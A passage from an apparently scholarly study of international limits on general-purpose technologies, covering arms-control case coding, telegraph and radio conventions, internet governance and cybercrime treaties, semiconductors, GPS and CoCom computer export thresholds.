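The data support one half of the theory much more strongly than the other. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes with high distinguishability, but in only 4 of the 11 with low distinguishability. In three of the 18, the victors of a war imposed the agreement on the losers.

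The evidence on integration is much weaker. Among technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, states reached agreements in three of six episodes involving niche technologies and one of five involving integrated ones. If the four agreements had fallen at random among the 11 episodes, at least three would have been in the niche group about 35% of the time. Vaynman and Volpe rely less on such counts than on the form of the agreements and what negotiators wrote. That is reasonable with so few cases, but it makes their conclusions depend more on their judgement in coding each one.

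Some of that coding is open to dispute. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology are both graded low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration. Yet chemicals go into the detection-constraint zone, where agreements are possible, and biotechnology goes into the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry had few secrets left by the 1990s, whereas biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries. They may well be right, but they reached this view by studying the disputes over the treaties they were trying to explain. If chemicals were also placed in the dead zone, agreements would be almost as common in integrated episodes (two of six) as in niche ones (two of five).

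Motor vehicles raise a similar problem. Vaynman and Volpe place them in the dead zone because a pickup truck can carry a machine gun, and they count the absence of any agreement as strong support. Their case study mentions no attempt to negotiate one. They classed early rifles, which also had no agreements, as "neutral" because states had little to gain from a limit. The same reasoning would make motor vehicles neutral too. They also discuss the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned space-based missile defences, under the period that ended in 1970. Filing it by its date would give the dead zone a second agreement.

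Vaynman and Volpe do count one agreement in this zone, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons and has no inspection system. Such a treaty would be unlikely if the zone were dead, as their theory holds. They code it as moderate support for the theory because the Soviet Union cheated extensively and later talks on inspections failed. They suggest that the United States signed because it saw little military value in these weapons, had already decided to give up its own, and wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. On this account, states can agree without verification when they think a rival would gain very little by cheating. Daley adds that ordinary political disputes over biodefence and export controls also hindered the later talks, so the nature of the technology was only part of the problem.

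### What armed forces would give up

Some of the loss from restricting a general-purpose technology is military. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023) studied how electricity changed armed forces between the mid-nineteenth century and the First World War, with some evidence from later decades. Armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, radio, and electrical systems for aiming and firing guns, rather than the electrical weapons many people at the time expected. One magazine had predicted in 1911 that invisible currents would blow up enemy ammunition stores by 1950. Dreadnought battleships, which transformed naval warfare, depended on electrical communications and range finders to coordinate their long-range fire.

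The military changes that electricity brought took decades. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only half of its battle fleet had director firing, in which one central position controls a ship's guns. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Electricity also increased military power indirectly, by making factories more productive. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany together.

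Armed forces depended on civilian industry for electricity. The US Army at first preferred direct current for its coastal forts, then switched to alternating current because civilian power companies used it and separate systems cost too much. A treaty banning only military electricity would have required separating forts from the power supply that also served nearby towns.

Britain benefited more from electricity than Russia did. Russia's output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Its army trained scientists and subsidised electrical firms, but still depended on foreign suppliers for vital parts. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio. Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, which needed a much narrower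 base of skills. Russia's best submarines matched foreign ones, which suggests that general backwardness does not fully explain its failure with electricity.

The paper acknowledges the limits of a single case, and its comparison is imperfect because Russian submarines relied on German engines. It is about military effectiveness, not treaties, but its findings bear on how much military strength a country would lose under a limit. If two rivals lost equal strength by giving up a technology, neither would be weaker relative to the other. With electricity, Britain would have lost more than Russia because it had the stronger electrical industry. A leading power in that position has a military reason as well as an economic one to refuse a limit.

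## Electricity, telegraphy and radio: common standards without general limits on use

The telegraph was the first electrical system that had to work across borders. States have made international rules for telegraphy since the mid-nineteenth century and for radio since 1906. Nearly all of these rules concern compatibility and do not limit what telegraphy or radio may be used for.

### The telegraph convention of 1865

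Early telegraph networks stopped at national borders. In 1852 the office at Strasbourg had one French employee and one from the Grand Duchy of Baden. The French employee wrote out each telegram from Paris and handed it to his colleague, who translated it into German and sent it on. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), now the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes this arrangement in *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*. Prussia and Austria signed the first fully international telegraph treaty in 1849, and groups of states soon made others. By the early 1860s a single telegram could fall under three conventions with slightly different rules.

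In 1865 France brought European states together in Paris to replace this patchwork with one convention. France did not invite Britain, where private companies still ran the telegraph. Twenty states signed on 17 May, after two and a half months of talks. Only 11 of the 63 articles were new, according to ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015).

Under the *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris* (ITU, 1865), the signatories kept the Morse apparatus for international lines only "provisionally" (translated from the French), so they could later adopt something better. They set a uniform charge for telegrams sent by the same route between any two member states. The charge covered 20 words and rose by half for every further ten. Russia and Turkey could charge more for their distant eastern territories. Everyone had the right to send international telegrams, and governments promised to protect the secrecy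 of messages.

All of this encouraged people to use the telegraph. The convention also allowed restrictions, but each state decided alone whether to impose them. A government could stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws, public order or morals, as long as it told the sender at once. It could also suspend its international service indefinitely, on some or all lines, if it notified the other governments. Private users could write in cipher only between states that both allowed it. A state that banned ciphers still had to pass on enciphered messages in transit, one of the few ways the convention reduced a government's control over its own wires.

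The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, called the meeting "a veritable Peace Congress" because he thought quick communication would clear up the misunderstandings that cause wars. The minutes, reprinted in *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965), show that he also assured the delegates before they left that the convention only regulated a telegraph service and would not affect political relations between their governments. Denmark and Prussia, which had been at war the year before, both signed. The delegates rejected a French proposal for a permanent commission, and the bureau that the members set up three years later did only administrative work. This was enough because a state that ignored the common rules mostly cut off its own citizens from the network.

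### Radio and the Marconi company

The first international dispute over radio concerned the Marconi company, which refused to accept messages at its shore stations from ships with other makers' equipment, except in emergencies. Competitors accused it of seeking a world monopoly. Marconi replied that they were trying to profit from the expensive stations his company had built. The quarrel reached the American trade press in Electrical World and Engineer's *Mr. Marconi and His Critics* (1902).

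Germany had a commercial reason to call an international radio conference, and nine countries met in Berlin in 1903. The head of the German delegation opened the conference by calling for rules against any attempt to impose one radio system on the others. George Codding's history of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which the ITU reproduces in part, describes the speech as a direct attack on Marconi. In a popular account, the German emperor called the conference because a Marconi station had refused a telegram from his brother, Prince Heinrich, in 1902. Kirsten Lykkebo's *Frem mod den første internationale radiotelegrafiske konvention i 1906* treats this as an often-repeated anecdote.

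In November 1906, 27 countries signed a full convention in Berlin. The convention, printed in English in the US Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907), required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system each used. But a government could exempt some of its coastal stations if others in the same region served the public. Six signatories, including Britain, Italy and Japan, also stayed out of a supplementary agreement that extended the requirement to messages between ships. Italy declared that it could not ratify the convention until its contracts with Marconi ran out, unless the company agreed to an earlier date.

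The convention ended the Marconi company's power to exclude other users, so more ships could now use radio. A 1907 newspaper report, *Wireless Systems*, described the convention as "depriving a British company of predominance", but the company lost only that power. The signatories also agreed to give distress calls absolute priority and, as far as possible, to avoid disturbing one another's stations. Those two rules applied to naval and military stations too, but states otherwise kept "their entire liberty" over them.

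### Sharing the spectrum

Unlike telegraph wires, two radio stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area can make both signals useless, so states have a common interest in preventing such interference. This is only partly a coordination problem, because a powerful transmitter can drown out a weak one and lose little itself, and a government may jam a foreign station on purpose. The victim does, however, usually notice the interference straight away.

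The early radio conferences dealt only with ships. The first conference to cover every kind of radio service met in Washington in 1927, according to the list of conferences in ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)*. Governments divided the usable frequencies among services such as broadcasting, shipping and aviation. In ITU's *Telecommunication Convention* (1932), they agreed to replace the Telegraph Union with the International Telecommunication Union. World conferences still allocate frequency bands to types of service, and each government then licenses stations within those bands.

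Spectrum allocation restricts how even the leading powers use radio. For example, a broadcaster can't move into a band that states have set aside for aircraft. The purpose, however, is to fit in as many users as possible. Under the current ITU constitution, member states must "endeavour" to use no more of the spectrum than they need, which leaves room for others, but the constitution doesn't limit how much radio a country may have.

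The powers that governments kept for themselves in 1865 have survived almost unchanged:

| | Telegraph, 1865 | Radio, 1906 | ITU constitution today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages that a state considers dangerous | The state may stop them | The telegraph rule applies | The state may stop telegrams and cut off other private communications |
| International service | Each state may suspend it | The telegraph rule applies | Each state may suspend it |
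| Interference | No rule | Stations avoid it as far as possible | Stations must not cause harmful interference |
| Military radio | No rule | "Entire liberty", except on interference and distress calls | "Entire freedom", with similar duties "so far as possible" |

Governments have widened one of these powers, and the rule on secrecy now lets them pass private messages to their own authorities to enforce national law. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, members were divided over whether the ITU's rules should also cover the internet.

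### Who gains from a common standard

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argues that states disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no state can gain unless another loses. They were not stuck with arrangements that everyone wanted to improve. In the earlier example of standards A and B, one state gets 4 and the other gets 3. In Krasner's account, the states' interests and relative power determine which one gets the 4.

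The same reasoning explains why some areas of communications have common rules and others don't. States created no shared system of rules for broadcasting to foreign audiences or observing other countries from satellites, where power was very unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. They did create one for the radio spectrum and telephone links, because no state could get what it wanted alone, and they changed its terms as power shifted. The ITU constitution now calls for "equitable access" to frequencies and satellite orbits, with attention to the special needs of developing countries. States that already had all the spectrum they wanted would have had little reason to ask for this clause.

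The Marconi affair supports only part of this argument. The conflict was plainly about how the gains would be divided, since Germany objected to a British company controlling the network. But the British government signed a convention that hurt Marconi, the leading company in the field, so an early lead in the technology did not decide the outcome. Britain may have cared more about reliable contact with its ships than about Marconi's profits.

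Krasner's argument corrects the view that setting standards is a friendly technical exercise. It doesn't weaken the historical claim about general-purpose technologies, however, because the losers in these disputes wanted a larger share of the spectrum so they could use radio more.

### The broadcasting convention of 1936

The nearest thing to an exception is a treaty on what stations may broadcast, the League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937). Governments agreed on the text at Geneva in September 1936, and 28 of them had signed it by the following May. They promised to prohibit, and stop without delay, any broadcast that incited people to acts against the internal order or security of a member's territory. They also promised to keep incitement to war against another member off the air, and to prohibit statements likely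 to harm international understanding if the people responsible knew, or ought to have known, that they were wrong. If a harmful error was broadcast anyway, the station had to correct it as soon as possible.

Each government had to include these duties in its instructions to state broadcasters and in the conditions it set for private ones. Disputes could go to arbitration or to the Permanent Court of International Justice. The convention created no inspection body and had little need for one, since anyone with a suitable receiver could listen for violations.

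This was a narrow purpose ban. Viscount Cranborne, who had signed for Britain, told Parliament that the articles on accuracy "do not affect the right of propaganda" and prohibited only falsehoods on questions of fact. He added that most of the other duties applied only between countries that had signed (Hansard, 1937).

The 1936 broadcasting convention came into force in April 1938. The United Nations treaty list shows that 21 countries had joined by 1940, including Britain and France but not Germany, Italy, Japan or the United States. Italy had taken a prominent part in the negotiations but withdrew its delegation before the signing, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Influence of Radio*. The Soviet Union signed with a declaration, printed by the League of Nations in 1936, that the convention should create no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations. It did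 not ratify until the 1980s. Some signatories also expected to need other remedies. Belgium stated that the convention did not affect any right it had to jam improper foreign broadcasts, and Spain reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda "by all possible means" if the treaty's procedure was too slow.

The convention thus placed no duties on Germany, Italy or Japan, and war broke out in Europe 17 months after it came into force. The Soviet Union and several of its allies joined between 1983 and 1985, while the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice that they were leaving. France said its new broadcasting law did not seem compatible with the treaty. The timing suggests a Cold War quarrel over foreign broadcasts, although the Dutch gave notice shortly before the Soviet ratification reached the United Nations. The convention still has members, and Liberia joined in 2005.

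This case shows that states have restricted a use of radio by treaty. But the convention set no general limit on radio, because it did not restrict who could build a transmitter, how many they could build or what else they could broadcast, and several leading powers never accepted it. Difficulty detecting violations and governments' reluctance to give up an activity usually occur together, but here violations were easy to detect, though governments could argue about whether a broadcast was false or inflammatory. The treaty was weak mainly because some governments valued their own propaganda more than an end to everyone else's.

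### Electric power

Electric power needed fewer international rules than messages did, because a country could build a useful grid without connecting it to its neighbours'. Manufacturers in different countries used different voltages, frequencies and fittings, which made trade harder. Engineers founded the International Electrotechnical Commission in 1906 to agree on common terms and standards. Governments and companies can choose whether to adopt its standards, and many incompatible plugs survive because countries that already have millions of sockets installed see little reason to change them.

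People were afraid of electricity. After a series of deaths from overhead wires in the late 1880s, New York forced companies to put their cables underground. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the accidents to argue for a complete ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. British engineers had already drawn up rules in 1882 to prevent fires from electric lighting, and American insurers spread safe wiring by offering cheaper cover for buildings that followed their codes. City authorities, national governments, professional bodies and insurers introduced these safety measures without a treaty.

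Nobody appears to have proposed an international limit on generating or using electricity. Fearon warned that governments may not propose limits they expect to be unenforceable, but this is less relevant here because the dangers people worried about did not cross borders. A badly insulated cable in New York threatened people there, and the city could bury it regardless of what London or Berlin did with their cables.

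## The internet: shared management and crime treaties instead of limits on use

The internet needs common rules for the same reason the telegraph did, but governments never wrote a founding treaty for it like the one of 1865. It grew out of research funded by the US military, and by the time most governments took an interest, engineers and companies were already running the shared systems. Governments have since argued over who should manage those systems. They have made treaties against online crime, but no treaty that limits how much of the internet a country may build or use.

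### Standards, names and numbers

Most of the core technical standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers who take part as individuals rather than as delegates of states. The IETF publishes its standards free of charge and can't force anyone to adopt them. It has little need to, because equipment that formats data differently can't exchange data with other equipment.

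Names and addresses also need a central record. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has coordinated this record since 1998. The root zone file, at the top of the naming system, lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .org or .fr. If rival lists gave different servers for .org, the same web address could take users in different countries to different sites.

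Until 2016 ICANN did this work under a contract with the US government. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone file, needed permission from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, for each change. In March 2014 the government announced that it would give up this role, but it ruled out any "government-led or inter-governmental organization solution" as a replacement. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed that condition (ICANN, 2014). Critics, including some members of Congress, warned that authoritarian governments could take control. Four US states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge refused to block it.

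The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and later that month Verisign stopped needing permission to change the file. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) quotes the IETF's chairman, Jari Arkko, calling it a good day but "also in many ways just like previous days". Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016) records that an ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, took over the work. The United States kept a seat on the committee through which governments advise ICANN.

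A leading state thus gave up legal authority over a general-purpose technology, though it accepted no limit on its own use. That authority was also worth less than it seemed, because if Washington had used it to cut off a rival, other countries would have had a strong reason to set up their own root zone. ICANN has been cautious for similar reasons. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains, saying its job was to keep the internet working.

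### The dispute over who should be in charge

ICANN and the IETF are examples of "multistakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments all take part. Russia, China and some other states want more decisions made by intergovernmental bodies such as the ITU, where only states vote. Before 2016 they could point out that the United States had a formal role in overseeing ICANN that no other government had.

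The United Nations held a World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Geneva meeting could not settle how to govern the internet and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group. At Tunis, governments agreed on a compromise text. It described internet governance as a task for governments, companies and civil society "in their respective roles", but reserved authority over public policy for states. It also called for "enhanced cooperation" among governments without naming a body to carry it out. BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation a phrase searching for an institution* notes that nobody has created one since.

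The two camps clashed openly at Dubai in December 2012, when 151 states met to revise the ITU's 1988 telecommunications treaty. Some delegations wanted the treaty to give each country the right to regulate the "national segment" of the internet. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and five others announced a text giving states the right to manage names and addresses. The United States, Britain and their allies kept the internet out of the treaty, and a Russian proposal on the internet became a non-binding resolution. The chairman asked for a "sense of the room" on this resolution, saw a majority of name plates go up, and declared it adopted. Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*, reported that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected because the ITU normally decides by consensus.

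The conference held its only official vote the next evening, on a clause giving states a right of access to international telecommunication services. The clause grew out of a proposal by Sudan and Cuba, both under US sanctions. It passed, and the United States, Britain, Sweden and others announced that they would not sign the treaty. Of the eligible states, 89 signed and 55 did not. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment company Cisco, thought this clause did more than any other disagreement to split the conference. But Ermert had reported before the vote that the United States and European countries would refuse any treaty that touched the internet even slightly, so the clause may only have hastened their refusal.

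Neither dispute at Dubai was about limiting the internet. In one, Sudan and Cuba wanted more access to it. In the other, states wanted recognition of their authority to regulate their "national segment", which they could then have used as much or as little as they chose. The treaty's final text excludes the content of communications, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries*.

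Governments reviewed the summit's results after twenty years and adopted an outcome document by consensus on 17 December 2025. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* reports that the document made the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly policy discussion with no decision-making power, a permanent part of the United Nations. Delegates again disagreed about the balance between the multistakeholder model and state sovereignty. The next review is due in 2035.

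### How the crime treaties work

Two conventions require states to punish certain acts online and to help one another collect evidence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025.

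| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 82 parties (June 2026) | 96 signatures, 3 of the 40 ratifications it needs (December 2026) |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| Russia and China | Have not signed | Have signed |
| Evidence sharing covers | Any criminal offence | The convention's own offences, and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

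The count in the first column comes from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), and the count in the second comes from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The Budapest Convention also has influence beyond its members. According to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*, more than 164 countries have used it as a guide or model for their own laws.

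The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (full text in Council of the European Union, 2025) requires each party to criminalize certain acts under its own law, including breaking into a computer system, intercepting private data, online fraud, distributing child sexual abuse material and sharing intimate images without consent. Each party must also give its police powers to preserve, search and seize data, and to intercept messages in serious cases.

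Suppose police in one country trace a fraud to an email account on a server in another. They call the other country's contact point, which has to be available day and night, and ask it to have the data preserved. The provider then keeps the data for at least 60 days while the police prepare a formal request. The second country carries out that request under its own law. It can refuse if the act is not a crime there, if helping would harm its sovereignty or security, or if it has substantial grounds to believe the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

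The article on hacking tools comes closest to restricting a technology. States must criminalise making, selling or possessing a program designed mainly for offences such as illegal access, but only when the person intends to use it for such an offence. The same program stays legal for authorised security testing, and a state may opt out of most of the article. This is a narrow ban based on purpose, and it applies to individuals more than to governments.

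States can also escape the obligations fairly easily. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry on the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, and all three rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also declared that it is not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it said contradict Islamic law and its national law.

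### The human-rights objections

Russia proposed the UN convention, and the General Assembly voted to start work on it in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 30 abstentions. Russia's early drafts alarmed civil society groups and large technology companies. States eventually agreed on a much narrower treaty. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* reports that the treaty covers hacking and fraud, and that Russia now plans to ratify it with reservations.

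Critics still fear that authoritarian governments will use the treaty against their opponents. A government could set a four-year sentence for insulting its leaders, then ask other states for a critic's messages as evidence of a serious crime. Providers may have to keep the data collection secret, so the critic might never find out about it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, add that states have not agreed on how far independent groups may take part in meetings on implementing the treaty.

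Defenders of the convention can point to an article that forbids reading it as permission to suppress human rights, a requirement that police powers be proportionate, and the grounds on which a state can refuse a request. In the final negotiations, Iran tried to remove several of these safeguards by vote and lost every vote (Walker and Oliveira, 2024, *The final call*). Unlike Russian law, the convention does not require everyone's traffic to be stored. The Budapest Convention also provides for interception and covers evidence of any crime, though it has a different group of members.

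The replies are good where the country holding the data is willing to refuse a request. But the convention permits refusal in political cases without ever requiring it, and it leaves review by courts and other bodies to national law. Someone whose data is held in a country friendly to the government pursuing them therefore gets little protection. Two such governments could probably have shared the evidence without the convention, so the added danger may come mostly from states that process foreign requests routinely without looking closely at each one.

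The treaty could also expand, as states are already negotiating a supplementary protocol, with a meeting due in January 2027. Russia has proposed offences involving extremism and "historical content", along with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through information technology. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand reply that nobody has yet shown a gap in existing laws and treaties. Even the Russian draft, the broadest of these proposals, would ban things people do with the network without restricting the network itself.

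### Voluntary norms for states

The crime conventions deal mainly with private offenders. For governments' own operations, UN members have only voluntary norms, although they also accept that existing international law applies in cyberspace. The best-known norms are eleven that a group of government experts agreed on in 2015. Under these, states should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime or knowingly let others use their territory for attacks.

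After years of temporary working groups, states agreed in July 2025 to create a permanent UN forum on the security of information and communications technologies (ICT), called the Global Mechanism. At its first meeting, in March 2026, states did not agree on an agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the first full session, from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian association NAMIB. Smaller groups on particular themes are due to meet from 7 to 11 December.

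These norms resemble the rules on behaviour that Vaynman and Volpe recommend when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. An attack program can sit on any ordinary computer, so inspectors looking for one would have to see many of a country's other secrets. But the difficulty of verification can't fully explain the lack of a binding ban on attacking hospitals or power grids, since states could sign one and rely on their intelligence services to catch violators, as they did with the Outer Space Treaty. Governments also find these operations useful. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, observes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced efforts to agree on norms.

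### Filtering and shutdowns

Governments do restrict the internet at home. China has long blocked many foreign sites and services. Egypt cut off almost the whole country for several days during the protests of early 2011, and Indian authorities cut off Kashmir for months from August 2019. Russia's "Yarovaya law" of 2016 made telecom companies store the contents of users' messages for six months and records of who contacted whom for three years.

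No treaty required any of this. The ITU constitution leaves each state free to suspend its international service, much as the telegraph convention did. A government can block a news site whether or not its neighbours do the same, so restriction at home doesn't raise the problem of mutual restraint.

These cases also show that governments sometimes restrict a general-purpose technology despite its value. Some will accept large economic losses for political control, at least for a while, but they usually try to limit those losses. China blocks selected services but lets its companies keep trading online, and Egypt restored its connections within a week.

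Russia can use filters on its own to hide a foreign publisher's articles from most readers in Russia, but it needs another government's help to prosecute the publisher. A treaty could help with this, which gives Russia a reason to seek international offences such as extremism.

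## Computers, chips and satellite navigation: military origins and the loss of state control

The US military funded the network that became the internet, and in the 1950s and early 1960s it was also a leading customer for computers and chips. A government has far more influence over a technology when it is a major buyer than when civilian buyers dominate, so these years were probably its best chance to restrict computing. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), Ruttan examines six general-purpose technologies that American military research and purchasing helped develop: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space systems. He argues that the world's technology would be vastly different without that spending.

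Some of Ruttan's evidence is loose. Jurgen Brauer's *Review article* (2007) calls the research "too casual to support the conclusions drawn". For example, Ruttan puts military purchases at almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960, but Commerce Department figures put the whole federal government's share at 48%, its highest in any year between 1955 and 1977. He also writes that IBM's 360 computers ran on integrated circuits, although IBM had decided against them. The history of the integrated circuit supports the narrower claim that government orders made an existing invention cheap much sooner than civilian demand would have.

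### How government orders created a civilian market

An integrated circuit combines many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first in 1958 with the company's own money, though it knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, early integrated circuits replaced only a handful of components and sold for many times the price of separate transistors. Few civilian buyers had a reason to pay that much, but missile and spacecraft designers did because they had to save weight and power.

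In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, credited military agencies with giving suppliers a market and a motive to build production lines. He ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, one of those suppliers.

Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, explains how those orders led to a commercial market. Manufacturers learned by producing, and each doubling of their cumulative output cut the cost of a device by 20 to 30%. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, bring the cost down to between 3 and 11% of its original level. The first doublings came quickly because early output was small, and government orders paid for them.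 Cheaper chips then attracted computer makers, followed by manufacturers of industrial equipment and consumer goods.

| Year | US sales of integrated circuits ($ million) | Government share | Government purchases ($ million) | Computer makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0% |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 43 | 35% |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | 149 | 44% |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | 241 | 36% |
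| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | 208 | 37.5% |

The sales and shares are Mowery's, and multiplying them gives the government's purchases. Estimates for the early years vary, and the government's share in 1965 is 72% in another series, but both series show the same decline. The government spent about 60 times as much on integrated circuits in 1974 as in 1962, but its share of the market fell to a fifth because civilian demand grew much faster.

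Computers followed a similar course. IBM put its 650 model into full production partly because it expected the federal government to buy 50 of the 250 machines in its sales forecast. IBM eventually sold 1,800. By 1966, federal installations made up no more than a tenth of the computers in use in the United States.

### Why the government shared the technology

The US government could have kept more of this technology to itself. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in late 1947, and its managers worried that the armed forces would classify it. Partly to find out whether they would, Bell Labs gave senior military researchers a private demonstration in June 1948, and the military did not ask for secrecy. Three years later the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a Bell Labs symposium on transistors.

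Other policies spread the knowledge further. The armed forces required each chip supplier to have a "second source", meaning another American company that could make an identical part, so suppliers had to share designs and production methods with competitors. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case and began licensing its semiconductor patents to everyone at nominal rates. Mowery contrasts the US military's openness about computers with the attitude of the British and Soviet armed forces. American officers seem to have believed they would need a large civilian industry to develop and exploit computers. If so, restricting computing would have reduced the military strength they could gain from it.

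But that industry soon stopped depending on them. By the 1970s military chips often lagged behind commercial ones, partly because military purchasing was slow. In 1980 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. It planned to spend just over $200 million over six years, but the programme ran for ten, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. The department also restricted commercial use of the results because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them. Intel refused to take part. *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity* (Ruttan, 2008) finds that the military has declined as a source of new general-purpose technologies since at least the mid-1980s.

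Jade Leung's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, models how power shifts between the state, firms and researchers over the life of a "strategic" general-purpose technology, one that matters to both the economy and national security. Each actor has its own goals, resources and constraints. They cooperate or conflict depending on how compatible these are, and their relationships change as the technology develops.

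In the 1950s the state had money and an urgent need, researchers had ideas, and chip firms wanted contracts. By 1980 the firms earned most of their money from civilian customers, and military secrecy could cost them sales. The state had lost much of its power as a customer, but it could still regulate what they sold and to whom.

Leung tested the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography and judged that it captured much of their history. A model with three actors whose relationships can change can fit many histories after the fact, so her predictions about AI are a better test. She expected legislation to constrain AI firms more, researchers to lose political influence, and the state to exert more control through tools such as export controls. Three years later, the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China, in line with her last prediction. The model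 is less informative about treaties because all three cases concern domestic politics.

### The internet and satellite navigation

The Defense Department's research agency set up the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in the late 1960s. In 1982 the department decided to move military operations to a separate network with encryption, MILNET, and leave the ARPANET to researchers. Because the military could separate its own traffic, it had less need to restrict everyone else's. By the mid-1990s the government had largely handed the internet over to private operators.

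The US military kept ownership and day-to-day control of the Global Positioning System (GPS). Until 2000 it deliberately degraded the signal for civilians, so that their receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres, and reserved an accurate encrypted signal for its own and allied forces. Civilian users got round this by using receivers at known locations to measure the error in the signal, so that a correction could be broadcast to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard itself ran such a service for ships.

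President Clinton ended the degradation of the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, making it about ten times more accurate. His administration said that the military could still deny the signal in a particular region during a conflict. Russia already had its own navigation satellites and Europe was planning some, so continuing to degrade the American signal would have given users a reason to switch. The United States imposed and lifted the restriction on its own, without a treaty.

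### CoCom and its rising thresholds

Export controls gave governments another way to influence who used computers. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used CoCom, an informal committee not based on a treaty, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each member enforced the lists under its own law. The committee allowed exceptions, and from the late 1960s members negotiated computer sales to China through it.

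In the 1980s CoCom measured computers by processing data rate, in bits per second. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* reported that US defence officials in 1985 spoke of a "red line" at 48 million bits per second for sales to the Soviet bloc. Commerce officials rejected the term but agreed that a threshold existed in practice. All 15 members had to approve any sale above it. *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S* (Lachica, 1985) reported that Washington had just stopped requiring licences for small machines below two million, including the Apple II.

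The limits then rose repeatedly. The Soviet-bloc threshold went from 48 million to 78 million, according to Tech Monitor. COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989) reported that in August 1989 CoCom lifted controls on personal computers of the type built around Intel's 80286 processor. In May 1990 the White House (1990) proposed decontrolling computers up to 275 million because personal computers were "readily available throughout the world anyway". It wanted to control fewer goods, but more strictly.

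Governments later switched to a different unit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows some changes to US rules. "Tier 3" was a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. The multilateral list was that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor.

| US rule | What the limit governed | Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | Definition of a supercomputer | 195 | 1,500 |
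| August 1999 | Licence-free sales to civilian users in Tier 3 | 7,000 | 12,300 |
| October 2000 | Advance notice of sales to Tier 3 | 12,500 | 28,000 |
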